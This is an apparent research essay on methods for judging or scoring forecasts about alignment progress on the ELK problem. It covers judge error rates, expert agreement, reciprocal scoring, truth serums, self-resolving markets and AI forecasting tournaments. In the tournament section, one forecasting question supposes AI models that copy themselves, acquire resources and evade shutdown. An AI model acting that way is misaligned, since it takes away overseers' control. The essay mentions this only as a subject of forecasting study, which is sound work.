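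Mistaken verdicts also make it harder to tell forecasters apart. With a perfect judge, it took about 336 questions to distinguish a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who mistakenly says 60%. With a judge who errs 10% of the time, it takes about 560 if both forecasters adjust their probabilities for the errors. If neither adjusts, it takes about 9,000, because the errors lower the chance of a yes verdict from 70% to 66%, which is only slightly closer to 70% than to 60%.

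All this assumes that there is a fact the judge can get wrong. But Wentworth wanted to know what he, or someone whose judgement he found informative, would think in hindsight. For that purpose, tailcalled's opinion is the outcome and can't be mistaken. One trader understood this and wanted to talk to tailcalled about "their current feelings on this" before offering to bet at least 15,000 mana against natural abstractions. A reader who trusts tailcalled can use the price as it stands, but a funder who wants to know about the research still has to estimate $e$.

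### How often experts agree

The best recent evidence on this comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which collected human judgements of AI safety research proposals to test whether AI models could judge them too. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. *TASTE* measures agreement by how often a researcher preferred the same one of two proposals as the researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

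Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% among judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues limited their final set of 92 comparisons to those in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimated agreement on this set at 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 of these comparisons in which a single outside researcher had scored both proposals.

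Agreement can be turned into a rough error rate. If two judges each err with probability $e$, independently, they agree with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. Here is what the four figures would mean for a market on an event with a true chance of 5%:

| Judgements | Agreement | Implied error rate | Right price | Chance the event is real after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 38% | 39% | 8% |
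| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 20% | 23% | 17% |
| Final 92 comparisons | 77% | 13% | 17% | 26% |
| The 50 scored by one outsider | 83% | 9% | 13% | 34% |

So the 10% in the worked example is about as good as the experts got on comparisons chosen for being clear. A market's judge can't choose only clear cases, and tailcalled has to rule on natural abstractions even if the case is close.

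These figures don't transfer directly to the Manifold markets. The researchers were judging proposals for experiments whose results nobody yet knew, while a judge in October 2026 has four years of published results, which should make agreement easier. A commenter in the forum discussion of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. But the calculation counts judges as right when they agree, even if they share a fashionable mistake, and theoretical work may be harder to judge than experiments. It seems reasonable to put a careful single judge between 10% and 20%, but this is a guess, since nobody has measured how much experts agree about finished theoretical work in alignment.

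### Making one judge more reliable

The easiest remedy is to give worked examples. tailcalled offered to rate any past result a trader proposed, and linked to a list of what would and would not count as an achievement. Pfau gave one example on each side, though all the likely outcomes fell between them. He said that beating the current methods on a benchmark he was building would very likely not be enough, while a refinement of an existing proposal that demonstrably solved ELK very likely would be.

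A judge could also rate twenty past results before the market opens, while a second person rates the same twenty without seeing the judge's ratings. Two judges who each err 10% of the time should agree on about sixteen. Twenty cases are too few to measure the error rate precisely, but they would show whether the judge's idea of importance is very different from the second person's.

Judges should not trade in the markets they settle, and AdamK promised not to. A judge who holds shares profits from a particular verdict, and even small trades by insiders can move the price in a thin market. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes how bets of about 300 mana made one market's price jump in May 2023. The market's creator and one other person were placing increasingly large orders on yes, and other traders began to suspect that they had inside information. Insiders' bets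 do give other traders useful information, which is a reason to allow them, but a judge can provide the same information by posting an opinion every few months.

If a judge posts a draft verdict with reasons, readers can correct simple mistakes within days, such as a misreading of the proposal. Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements came from such misreadings and others from real differences over how well a technique would work. Trading should close before the draft appears, or traders will profit from guessing whether the judge will change the verdict.

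An AI would have been a poor judge in August 2026, though it would have been cheap and would never have lost interest. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the 92 comparisons. A reader pointed out that the test was a little unfair to the models, since only the humans had discussed their answers. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Gao's rules put the spirit of his question above the letter, and a judge with this fault would probably do the reverse.

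### Three judges, or a standing council

A panel reduces error if its members make different mistakes. If three judges each err 20% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, and with five judges this falls to 5.8%. Three such judges are about as good as the single judge in the worked example. But alignment researchers read the same forums, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the whole field is wrong about a programme and every judge shares the mistake. If each judge still errs 20% of the time overall, a panel of three is wrong 13% of the time, and no panel drawn from the field, however large, can get below 10%. Including a judge from outside the field would help more than adding a fourth from inside it.

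Discussion is less obviously useful than it seems. *TASTE*'s 15-point improvement, from 53% to 68%, compares all the judgements before discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Agreement over all judgements actually fell, from 53% to 49%. Among the strongly confident ones it rose from 59% to 68%, but on so few comparisons that this could easily be luck. Judges should therefore vote separately and record their votes before they talk. Here is how tailcalled's question might look with these remedies, with an invented probability:

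> This question covers work on natural abstractions first published between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030. It resolves yes if at least two of three named judges find that a result of this work either correctly predicted, before anyone had looked, which concepts a trained neural network would represent, or supplied a step without which a later alignment result would fail. Work in a new direction counts only if it depends on such a step. A result counts even if the judges no longer think the problem matters. The judges have posted their verdicts on 20 past results and will not trade. Researchers may advise them only in public. Trading closes on 31 December 2030. Each judge votes alone by 31 January 2031, and the panel publishes a draft verdict with reasons by 14 February and a final verdict by 14 March. One of two named deputies will replace each judge who does not vote. The probability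 of yes is 15%.

Few people would do all this for one market with thirty traders. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, has proposed spreading the effort over many questions. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list on his website that Open Philanthropy commissioned, refers many of its questions to a "resolution council", a group that would give its own judgement where no other source could settle a question. For example, the council would estimate how much computing the largest training run had used by a given date, or what share of economic output went to salaries. Traders could learn a standing council's habits from its earlier verdicts and correct for them, which they can't do with a judge who rules once every four years.

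According to the list, a council has to be willing to put in the effort. Even a willing council would be of little use for one of the list's questions, which is how much risk of extinction would come from the first training run of a given size. Having a council resolve this "defeats the point a bit", in the list's words, because the council might know no more than the forecasters. Whether ELK is still the crux of alignment is partly a question of this kind. A council could read any proof that researchers produce in the meantime, but without one its members will be voting on the same arguments that the traders had when they placed their bets.

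## Scoring forecasts that no event will settle

Suppose several people forecast in January 2022 how much of the ELK problem researchers would solve by the end of 2026. Nobody can look up the answer, and a panel or council could only add its own opinion. But economists and psychologists have devised ways to score such forecasts by comparing people's answers with each other instead of with an outcome.

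The question first needs clearer wording, because people could interpret "30% solved" in very different ways. One possible wording is "Of the expert work that ELK still required in January 2022, what percentage had people done by December 2026? Proving that ELK has no solution would count as finishing." Nobody will measure this percentage, but two people who answer 30% will mean roughly the same thing.

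The simplest scheme pays two people if their answers match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can check, and illustrates the weakness of this scheme with a game in which two players label a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, but doubts that the partner will, is more likely to match by writing "lynx". Similarly, a researcher who had found an obscure flaw in a popular ELK method would be more likely to be paid for ignoring it and giving the figure they expect from others.

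### Predicting the other team's median

Reciprocal scoring replaces the single partner with a team of good forecasters. As Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe it, the procedure for the ELK question would be:

1. The organiser recruits people with strong records on questions that did resolve, and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. The members of each team research the question, share what they find within the team, and each submit a forecast.
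3. The organiser works out each team's median.
4. Each member receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their own forecast and the other team's median.

This procedure is supposed to produce accurate forecasts even though it never checks them against the truth. Each member has to guess what capable, hard-working strangers will conclude, and the obvious way to do that is to do the same work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

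There may be other such points, though. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable, because anyone who departs from it loses the prize. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, and that the prize is worth the effort. They also assume that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer.

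That last assumption is doubtful for ELK. The safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed barely more often than chance before they talked. A forecaster who expects careful people to disagree this much may score better by guessing a round number that others will also guess.

Karger and colleagues discuss four other ways the scheme can go wrong. Forecasters may expect the other team to be biased, may know something the other team doesn't, may be lazy, or may have a friend on the other team. The remedies include recruiting people with good records, making them contribute visibly to their team's discussion, and keeping the teams anonymous. The remedy for private knowledge is to make the teams large. If each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, a team of fifty will miss it only $0.9^{50}=0.5\%$ of the time, so a forecaster who has read the article should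 use it. Teams of five would be more realistic for ELK, but they would miss the article 59% of the time.

### What the experiments tested

Karger and colleagues ran their first experiment in June 2021 with 1,284 members of the public, recruited online. This total excludes people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers. Each person answered ten questions about 30 June, such as the price of oil and the number of earthquakes worldwide. The researchers told one group that the five people closest to the outcomes would each win $100. They told a second group that the money would go to the five closest to a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In the third group, a lottery decided the winners.

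| Group | People | Median error score (lower is better) | Median forecast of earthquakes | Median forecast of new COVID cases in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 126 | 117,391 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | 130 | 118,030 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | 133 | 121,739 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 180 | 75,362 |

Scoring people against the panel worked about as well as scoring them against outcomes, and both worked better than a lottery. Scoring against outcomes did slightly better on a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast instead of only its midpoint.

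This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to try. But, as Lehmann points out, the experiment used a separate panel instead of two groups that predicted each other. The panel's members were competing to predict real outcomes, which tied their forecasts to the truth, and a panel on ELK would have no outcomes to predict. The last two columns of the table also suggest that people paid little attention to whom they were predicting. The group asked to match the superforecasters gave much the same answers as the group asked to match reality, and both were far from the superforecasters. Most people seem to have simply answered the question, though professional researchers with money at stake and a good idea of each other's opinions might try to predict each other instead.

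The second experiment used two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters. In the summer of 2020 they predicted American deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under each of thirteen policies, such as a national mask mandate. No event can show how many people would have been saved by a policy that nobody adopted. After two weeks without contact with each other, the teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

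The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and by the end of September the count was already almost three times that. Close agreement about the policies did not prevent a large error in the total. Later studies supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning large gatherings, but several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only 15%.

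Lehmann describes two related tests with mixed results. Atanasov and colleagues scored people against a combination of their peers' forecasts, which improved forecasts of unlikely events as much as the Brier score did. That is encouraging for questions about hard problems, where most probabilities are low. Court and colleagues rewarded people for guessing close to the median guess of a film's box-office revenue. The same people were much more accurate when the reward depended on the actual revenue, but the questions were different and may have been easier.

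### Prelec's truth serum

Under reciprocal scoring, someone who holds a minority opinion has a reason to hide it. Drazen Prelec's scheme is meant to remove that reason. As Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, explains, the high scores go to answers that are more common than people collectively predicted, not to the most common ones. Each respondent therefore states an opinion and also predicts what share of respondents will state each opinion. A respondent who states opinion $k$ scores

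$$\ln\frac{x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{x_j},$$

where $x_j$ is the share who stated opinion $j$, $y_j$ is the respondent's own prediction of that share, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions for $k$. (The organiser can also give the second part a different weight.)

Suppose 60% of researchers say ELK is mostly solved, and everyone predicted 45%. The first part of the score is $\ln(0.60/0.45)=0.29$ for those who said it was mostly solved and $\ln(0.40/0.55)=-0.32$ for those who said it wasn't. The second part penalises poor predictions. Here it is $-0.045$ for everyone, and it would have been zero for someone who had predicted 60%.

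Honesty pays because people's own opinions are evidence about how common those opinions are. Suppose everyone knows that either 40% or 10% of the field thinks ELK is mostly solved, and that the two are equally likely. A researcher who thinks so should raise the chance of the higher figure from 50% to 80%, since $0.4/(0.4+0.1)=0.8$. The others should lower it to 40%, so they will underestimate how common the minority opinion is. If everyone else is honest, the first part of the score is:

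| Share who think ELK is mostly solved | Score for saying "mostly solved" | Score for saying "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | −0.83 | 0.16 |

The researcher knows that this is a minority opinion either way. Yet stating it has an expected score of $0.8\times0.42-0.2\times0.83=0.17$, compared with $-0.12$ for siding with the majority.

The argument holds only if respondents start from the same assumptions and there are enough of them that one answer hardly moves the averages. They must also understand the incentive, or at least trust it. Lehmann calls the evidence for this family of schemes "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend using them, mainly because most are too complicated for people to see how their answers affect their reward.

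Even if it works perfectly, Prelec's scheme rewards people for honesty, not for being right. A score of 0.29 means that the opinion was surprisingly common, but ELK may still be mostly unsolved. The scheme is more useful for getting honest answers to a survey. In 2022 someone could have forecast the share of researchers who would call ELK mostly solved in 2026. A survey that used the scheme would then have settled the forecast, though the forecast would still have been about opinion.

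### Markets that settle themselves

The organiser of a market can also settle it at its closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, tested this with six people and virtual urns of black and white balls. In each of ten rounds, three people bet on an urn's share of black balls in a market that paid according to the true share. The other three bet on the same urn in a market that paid according to its closing price. Everyone saw the same balls drawn. The markets closed at a random moment, so nobody could count on setting the closing price with a last-second bet.

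The average squared error was 0.012 in the self-settling markets and 0.033 in the ordinary ones. Nearly all the difference comes from one round in which the ordinary market went badly wrong. Without that round, the averages are 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams suggest that people take the question at face value because it is the only thing they can expect everyone else to look at. A follow-up experiment in Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* again found practically equal accuracy.

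But an urn is a very favourable case, because every draw is real evidence, everyone interprets it the same way, and nobody cares what the answer is. In a market about ELK, a trader with an interest in the answer could push up the closing price, and no event would ever settle the market in favour of the traders who pushed it back down.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports, and report a probability. After each report the market ends with some small fixed chance. The last few people get a flat fee. Everyone else is paid by how much their report improved on the one before it, using the final report $r$ in place of the truth. Someone who moves the probability from $q'$ to $q$ receives

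$$r\ln\frac{q}{q'}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'}.$$

A forecaster who moves the forecast from 30% to 50% gains 0.17 if the final report is 60% and loses 0.17 if it is 20%. If everyone repeats the previous report, everyone scores zero.

The final report is a reasonable substitute for the truth because the last person has seen everybody else's reports. One person's lie should have little effect on it, since many later people will have added their own evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. Their proof assumes that everyone starts from the same assumptions, that their pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, and that enough people report later.

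The number of later reports needed can be large. If each person's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time, the formula in the proof requires 45 later reports to guarantee that someone expects the final report to be within one percentage point of their own true belief, whether they report honestly or lie. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula gives an upper limit. But Pfau's market on ELK research had attracted 14 traders, and Gao's had attracted 30. Srinivasan and colleagues consider tests with real people the most important next step.

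*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market using the evidence that traders submit rather than the last opinion. Its main example is a market on which language model is best at some task. Traders submit test questions with answers, and after a set number of questions the organiser draws the winner at random, with better odds for models that answered more of them correctly. This at least leaves evidence that outsiders can inspect. But it suits ELK badly, because a single sound counterexample outweighs any number of test cases that a method has passed.

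### When everyone is wrong together

The main objection to these schemes is that they reward agreement or honesty, and a small field can honestly agree on something false. If alignment researchers all overestimate progress on ELK because they read the same optimistic posts, two teams of them will predict each other very well. Such shared reading also violates the conditional independence that the proof for self-resolving markets needs.

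A small change to Karger and colleagues' own mathematical model shows how this works. In the model, each forecaster sees the truth plus some random error. Forecasters care somewhat about being right, with weight $a$, and the prize makes them care about being close to the average forecast, with weight $p$. A forecaster's best guess at the truth is also the best guess at the average, so honesty pays. Now suppose that a shared bias $b$ is added to what everybody sees. If nobody notices, every forecast is too high by $b$ on average, and nobody loses any money. If one forecaster does notice, and sees the figure $s$, the true best guess is $s-b$ but the others will probably say about $s$. The forecast that balances the two is

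$$f=s-\frac{a}{a+p}\,b.$$

If the bias is 20 points and the prize matters four times as much to the forecaster as being right, the forecaster corrects only 4 of those points. In the original model, a bigger prize makes forecasts more accurate because people work harder. Here it also makes the one person who has spotted the mistake hide more of it. This person can do better under Prelec's scheme, where an unpopular opinion can earn a high score, but the scheme does nothing about a mistake that nobody has spotted.

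People already bet large sums on questions settled by voters who are rewarded for matching the majority. Polymarket, a large prediction market, settles disputed questions by a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency UMA. They stake tokens on their votes, and the losing side's tokens go to the winners. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* calls this a Keynesian beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's worry that investors try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. The votes usually come out right, because the truth is the easiest thing for voters to agree on and their tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting the results.

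The difficult cases are more like ELK. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in outfits that were nearly suits. The voters were supposed to follow news organisations, which at first avoided the word "suit" and later began to use it. The voters changed sides several times before settling on no. A menswear expert said that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people wouldn't think of it as a suit, so the question may have had no correct answer.

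In February 2025, the voters who settle bets on Polymarket decided that an apparent minerals agreement between Ukraine and the United States did not count as a deal. In March, traders who had bet on yes called for another vote while Polymarket's staff were away. With two minutes left and yes ahead, an employee announced that the company's view was no. Voters nearly always follow the company's view, but they had no time to change their votes. The company then changed its view to yes, apparently to avoid being on the losing side, and yes won with 99%.

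Astral Codex Ten reports no other known case in which the system really broke down, and Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month. This good record comes mostly from questions where voters can look up what happened and anyone who votes against the facts can expect others to notice. Voters judging the state of ELK would have much less to look up.

### Questions that resolve, and rival camps

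One response is to include some questions that somebody can check. Lehmann notes that under an ordinary scoring rule, forecasters still do best by answering honestly when the organiser checks only some of the answers, as long as each has a chance of being selected. For example, people could forecast whether ten studies would replicate, and the organiser could pay to replicate one chosen at random. This won't work directly for ELK, because even the most expensive investigation would only produce another opinion. But the same people can answer related questions that will resolve, perhaps on whether ARC will publish a case that it says it fully understands. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) likewise recommends using measures of this kind to supplement accuracy on real outcomes rather than replace it.

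The checkable questions help the organiser choose whom to recruit, and they may expose a shared bias. If the whole group gives an average of 60% to twenty questions and only eight come true, its estimate of progress on ELK is probably too high as well. With only twenty questions, though, luck alone gives the share that come true a standard error of 11 percentage points. When choosing people, the organiser can reduce the effect of luck with the method in *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which scores each forecaster against the combination of other people's forecasts that best fits the outcomes. These scores predicted later performance more reliably than scores against the outcomes. But a good record doesn't guarantee good judgement on a new subject, as the forecasts of COVID deaths showed.

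The other reply is to draw the groups from different camps, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose two groups each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 20% of the time. An answer they agree on is right 94% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time if they always make the same ones.

Karger and colleagues mention a study by Scoblic and others that distinguished four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be good at predicting what each school would say. For ELK, however, rival camps break the assumption that careful people expect each other to reach the same answer. Someone who believes the figure is 40%, and knows that the other camp will say 5%, earns most by reporting 5%. The organiser therefore has to ask for people's own estimates separately from their predictions of the other camp. Here is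 a design that does so, with invented details:

On 1 February 2027 an organiser will put the question about ELK to four groups of ten: people who have worked at ARC, alignment researchers at AI companies, researchers who stopped working on ELK, and theoretical computer scientists who have never worked on alignment. By 1 April, without contact between groups, each person will submit an estimate, a prediction of each other group's median estimate, and probabilities for twenty questions about ELK research that will resolve by the end of 2028. The organiser will pay for accurate predictions of the medians and for good Brier scores on the twenty questions, but not for the estimates. Every forecast published in January 2022 will receive four scores, each the squared difference between the forecast and one group's median.

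Suppose the four medians are 40%, 25%, 5% and 10%, and that two people had forecast 30% and 10% in 2022. The 30% forecast scores better against the first two groups' medians, and the 10% forecast scores better against the last two. Averaging the four scores gives a tie, but the organiser could have broken it either way by adding another group similar to the first two or the last two. If all four medians had fallen between 5% and 15%, the 10% forecast would have scored better whichever group a reader trusted.

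## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress and AI risk

A forecasting tournament puts the same questions to many people and scores everyone by the same rule. Several tournaments since 2019 have been about AI, so there is some evidence on how well people forecast it. Most of their questions were about test scores or catastrophes, and very few were about alignment theory.

### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a tournament from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These were the first results:

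| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or more misses in four questions would have been about 5%. The forecasters had expected AI to reach 52% on MATH in 2025, which had seemed aggressive to Steinhardt, but AI nearly reached that score three years early.

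Robustness, the last row, was the only benchmark where forecasters expected more progress than occurred. It was also the only one close to safety research. The miss was under four points and inside the interval, so it is weak evidence for any broader conclusion.

The forecasters had little reason to work hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But neither excuse applies to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Steinhardt paid them about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026.

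The MATH result came out on the day of the deadline. The best score until then had been about 7%, so if the paper had appeared one day later, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. This could happen with any question that depends on a single breakthrough, as most questions about open theoretical problems do.

Hypermind's forecasters again missed the MMLU score badly in 2023, though the MATH score fell within their range. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions out of 111 and found that forecasters there had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports one large miss, a median forecast 20 points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many had expected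 companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran a much larger tournament from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and also for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or pandemics. (The results post counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the institute's later announcement has the numbers the other way round.)

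AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI risk after months of discussion. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by September 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

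| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, although their 8.6% for the Olympiad was about as wrong as Christiano's figure in his bet with Yudkowsky. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and the experts' medians were further off.

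The institute also tested two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. On average, individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

The no-change rule would be even harder to beat in a tournament on open problems. Suppose each of 100 problems has a 3% chance of being solved this year. A forecaster who follows the rule and gives every problem 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.0300, while one who correctly gives every problem 3% scores 0.0291. To do clearly better, a forecaster has to know which problems are more likely to be solved. Someone who can identify ten problems with a 20% chance each, and gives the other ninety their correct average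 of 1.1%, scores about 0.026. Even that lead is small enough that luck could hide it for years.

The institute had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. Until then, a good record of forecasting benchmarks is little reason to prefer one person's estimate of progress on ELK to another's.

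### Which answers would change people's minds

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eleven "sceptics" as nine superforecasters and two experts, all from the earlier tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Both groups read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

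The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. They and the organisers produced about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions, on which participants spent ten minutes each, and then asked four more, on which they spent about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the risk if it was.

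Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much each answer could be expected to teach a participant. Let $u$ be the participant's current estimate of the risk, $c$ the chance of a yes, and $u_1$ and $u_0$ the estimates after a yes and after a no. The value of the question is the expected gain in logarithmic score from learning the answer:

$$c\,D(u_1,u)+(1-c)\,D(u_0,u),\qquad D(a,b)=a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

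They also express this as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of finding out for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. These are the concerned group's five most valuable questions that resolve by 2030, in order. Each figure is a separate median, so the columns are not exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Value, % of maximum |
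|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.4% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2.0% |
| Testers find that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one-hour forecast) | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1.4% |
| Nearly the same question (ten-minute forecast) | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1.7% |
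| Someone has a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 24% | 1.5% |

The last question is the only one of the 37 that is directly about alignment theory. Another is partly theoretical. It was whether anyone would build a capable language model that never describes violence, and show this partly by "robust theoretical reasoning". The concerned group gave that a 10% chance.

A theoretical solution would cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, more than any other event on the list. It ranks only fifth because it is unlikely. Someone who held exactly these views, including a 5% chance of a solution, would have to raise the estimate to 26.2% if no solution came, and the question would be worth 1.9% of the maximum. With a 20% chance, it would be worth 8.7%. A tournament that selects questions this way will therefore tend to drop questions about unlikely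 events, even those that would matter most.

Sceptics also gave the solution a 5% chance, but their median estimate of the risk would stay at 0.10% with or without it. Many of them thought extinction unlikely because killing everyone is hard, and solving alignment would not change that. They also put less trust in theoretical arguments. The organisers wanted questions that mattered to both sides, but only one side cared about this one. The testers' question was the best they found for bringing the sides together, though its expected effect was to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

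A sceptic would also have found it hard to trust a yes to the theoretical question because of its wording. It required a "theoretical in-principle solution" that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work, so someone would have to determine who had thought carefully. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the forecasts may mostly show how closely participants expect those experts' opinions to track the danger. For both groups, the most valuable question resolving by 2030 was whether people on their own side would change their minds.

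### The current panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's current project, a three-year plan to survey experts, superforecasters and the general public every month. The panel started with 339 experts. In the early rounds, the experts expected AI to have large effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast these would come.

The panel's question closest to theory so far is about mathematics. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. One of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026.

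The topics the institute has highlighted since then do not include alignment research. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, on the fourth round, covers AI's effect on AI research and on technology companies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, covers when human-level AI might arrive and how long a task AI systems can complete. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, on the ninth round, covers cybercrime, democratic decline, catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. The answers could affect how urgent alignment seems, but would provide little evidence about whether anyone had solved part of it.

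The panel has also had trouble with a question that no event can settle. The institute asked for a metaprediction, which is a forecast of what people will later judge to have happened, not the probability that it happens. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a reader called titotal explained the resulting error in detail, and the institute corrected its report. It would be easy to make the same mistake with the Metaculus forecast of how many experts will be satisfied with alignment.

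### How prizes distort forecasts

The Brier score rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score, but in a tournament they may want to win instead. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that prizes for the top few places reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs.

Suppose a tournament has 20 entrants and one question, which everyone believes has a 10% chance of resolving yes. The best Brier score wins $10,000, and a random draw breaks ties. If 18 people report 0% and two report 100%, each of the 18 has a $0.9/18=5\%$ chance of winning, and each of the two has $0.1/2=5\%$. Nobody gains by switching sides. Anyone who switches to an honest 10% cannot win, because the first group will do better if the answer is no and the second if it is yes. The average forecast is still 10%, but the median, which most tournaments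 publish, is 0%.

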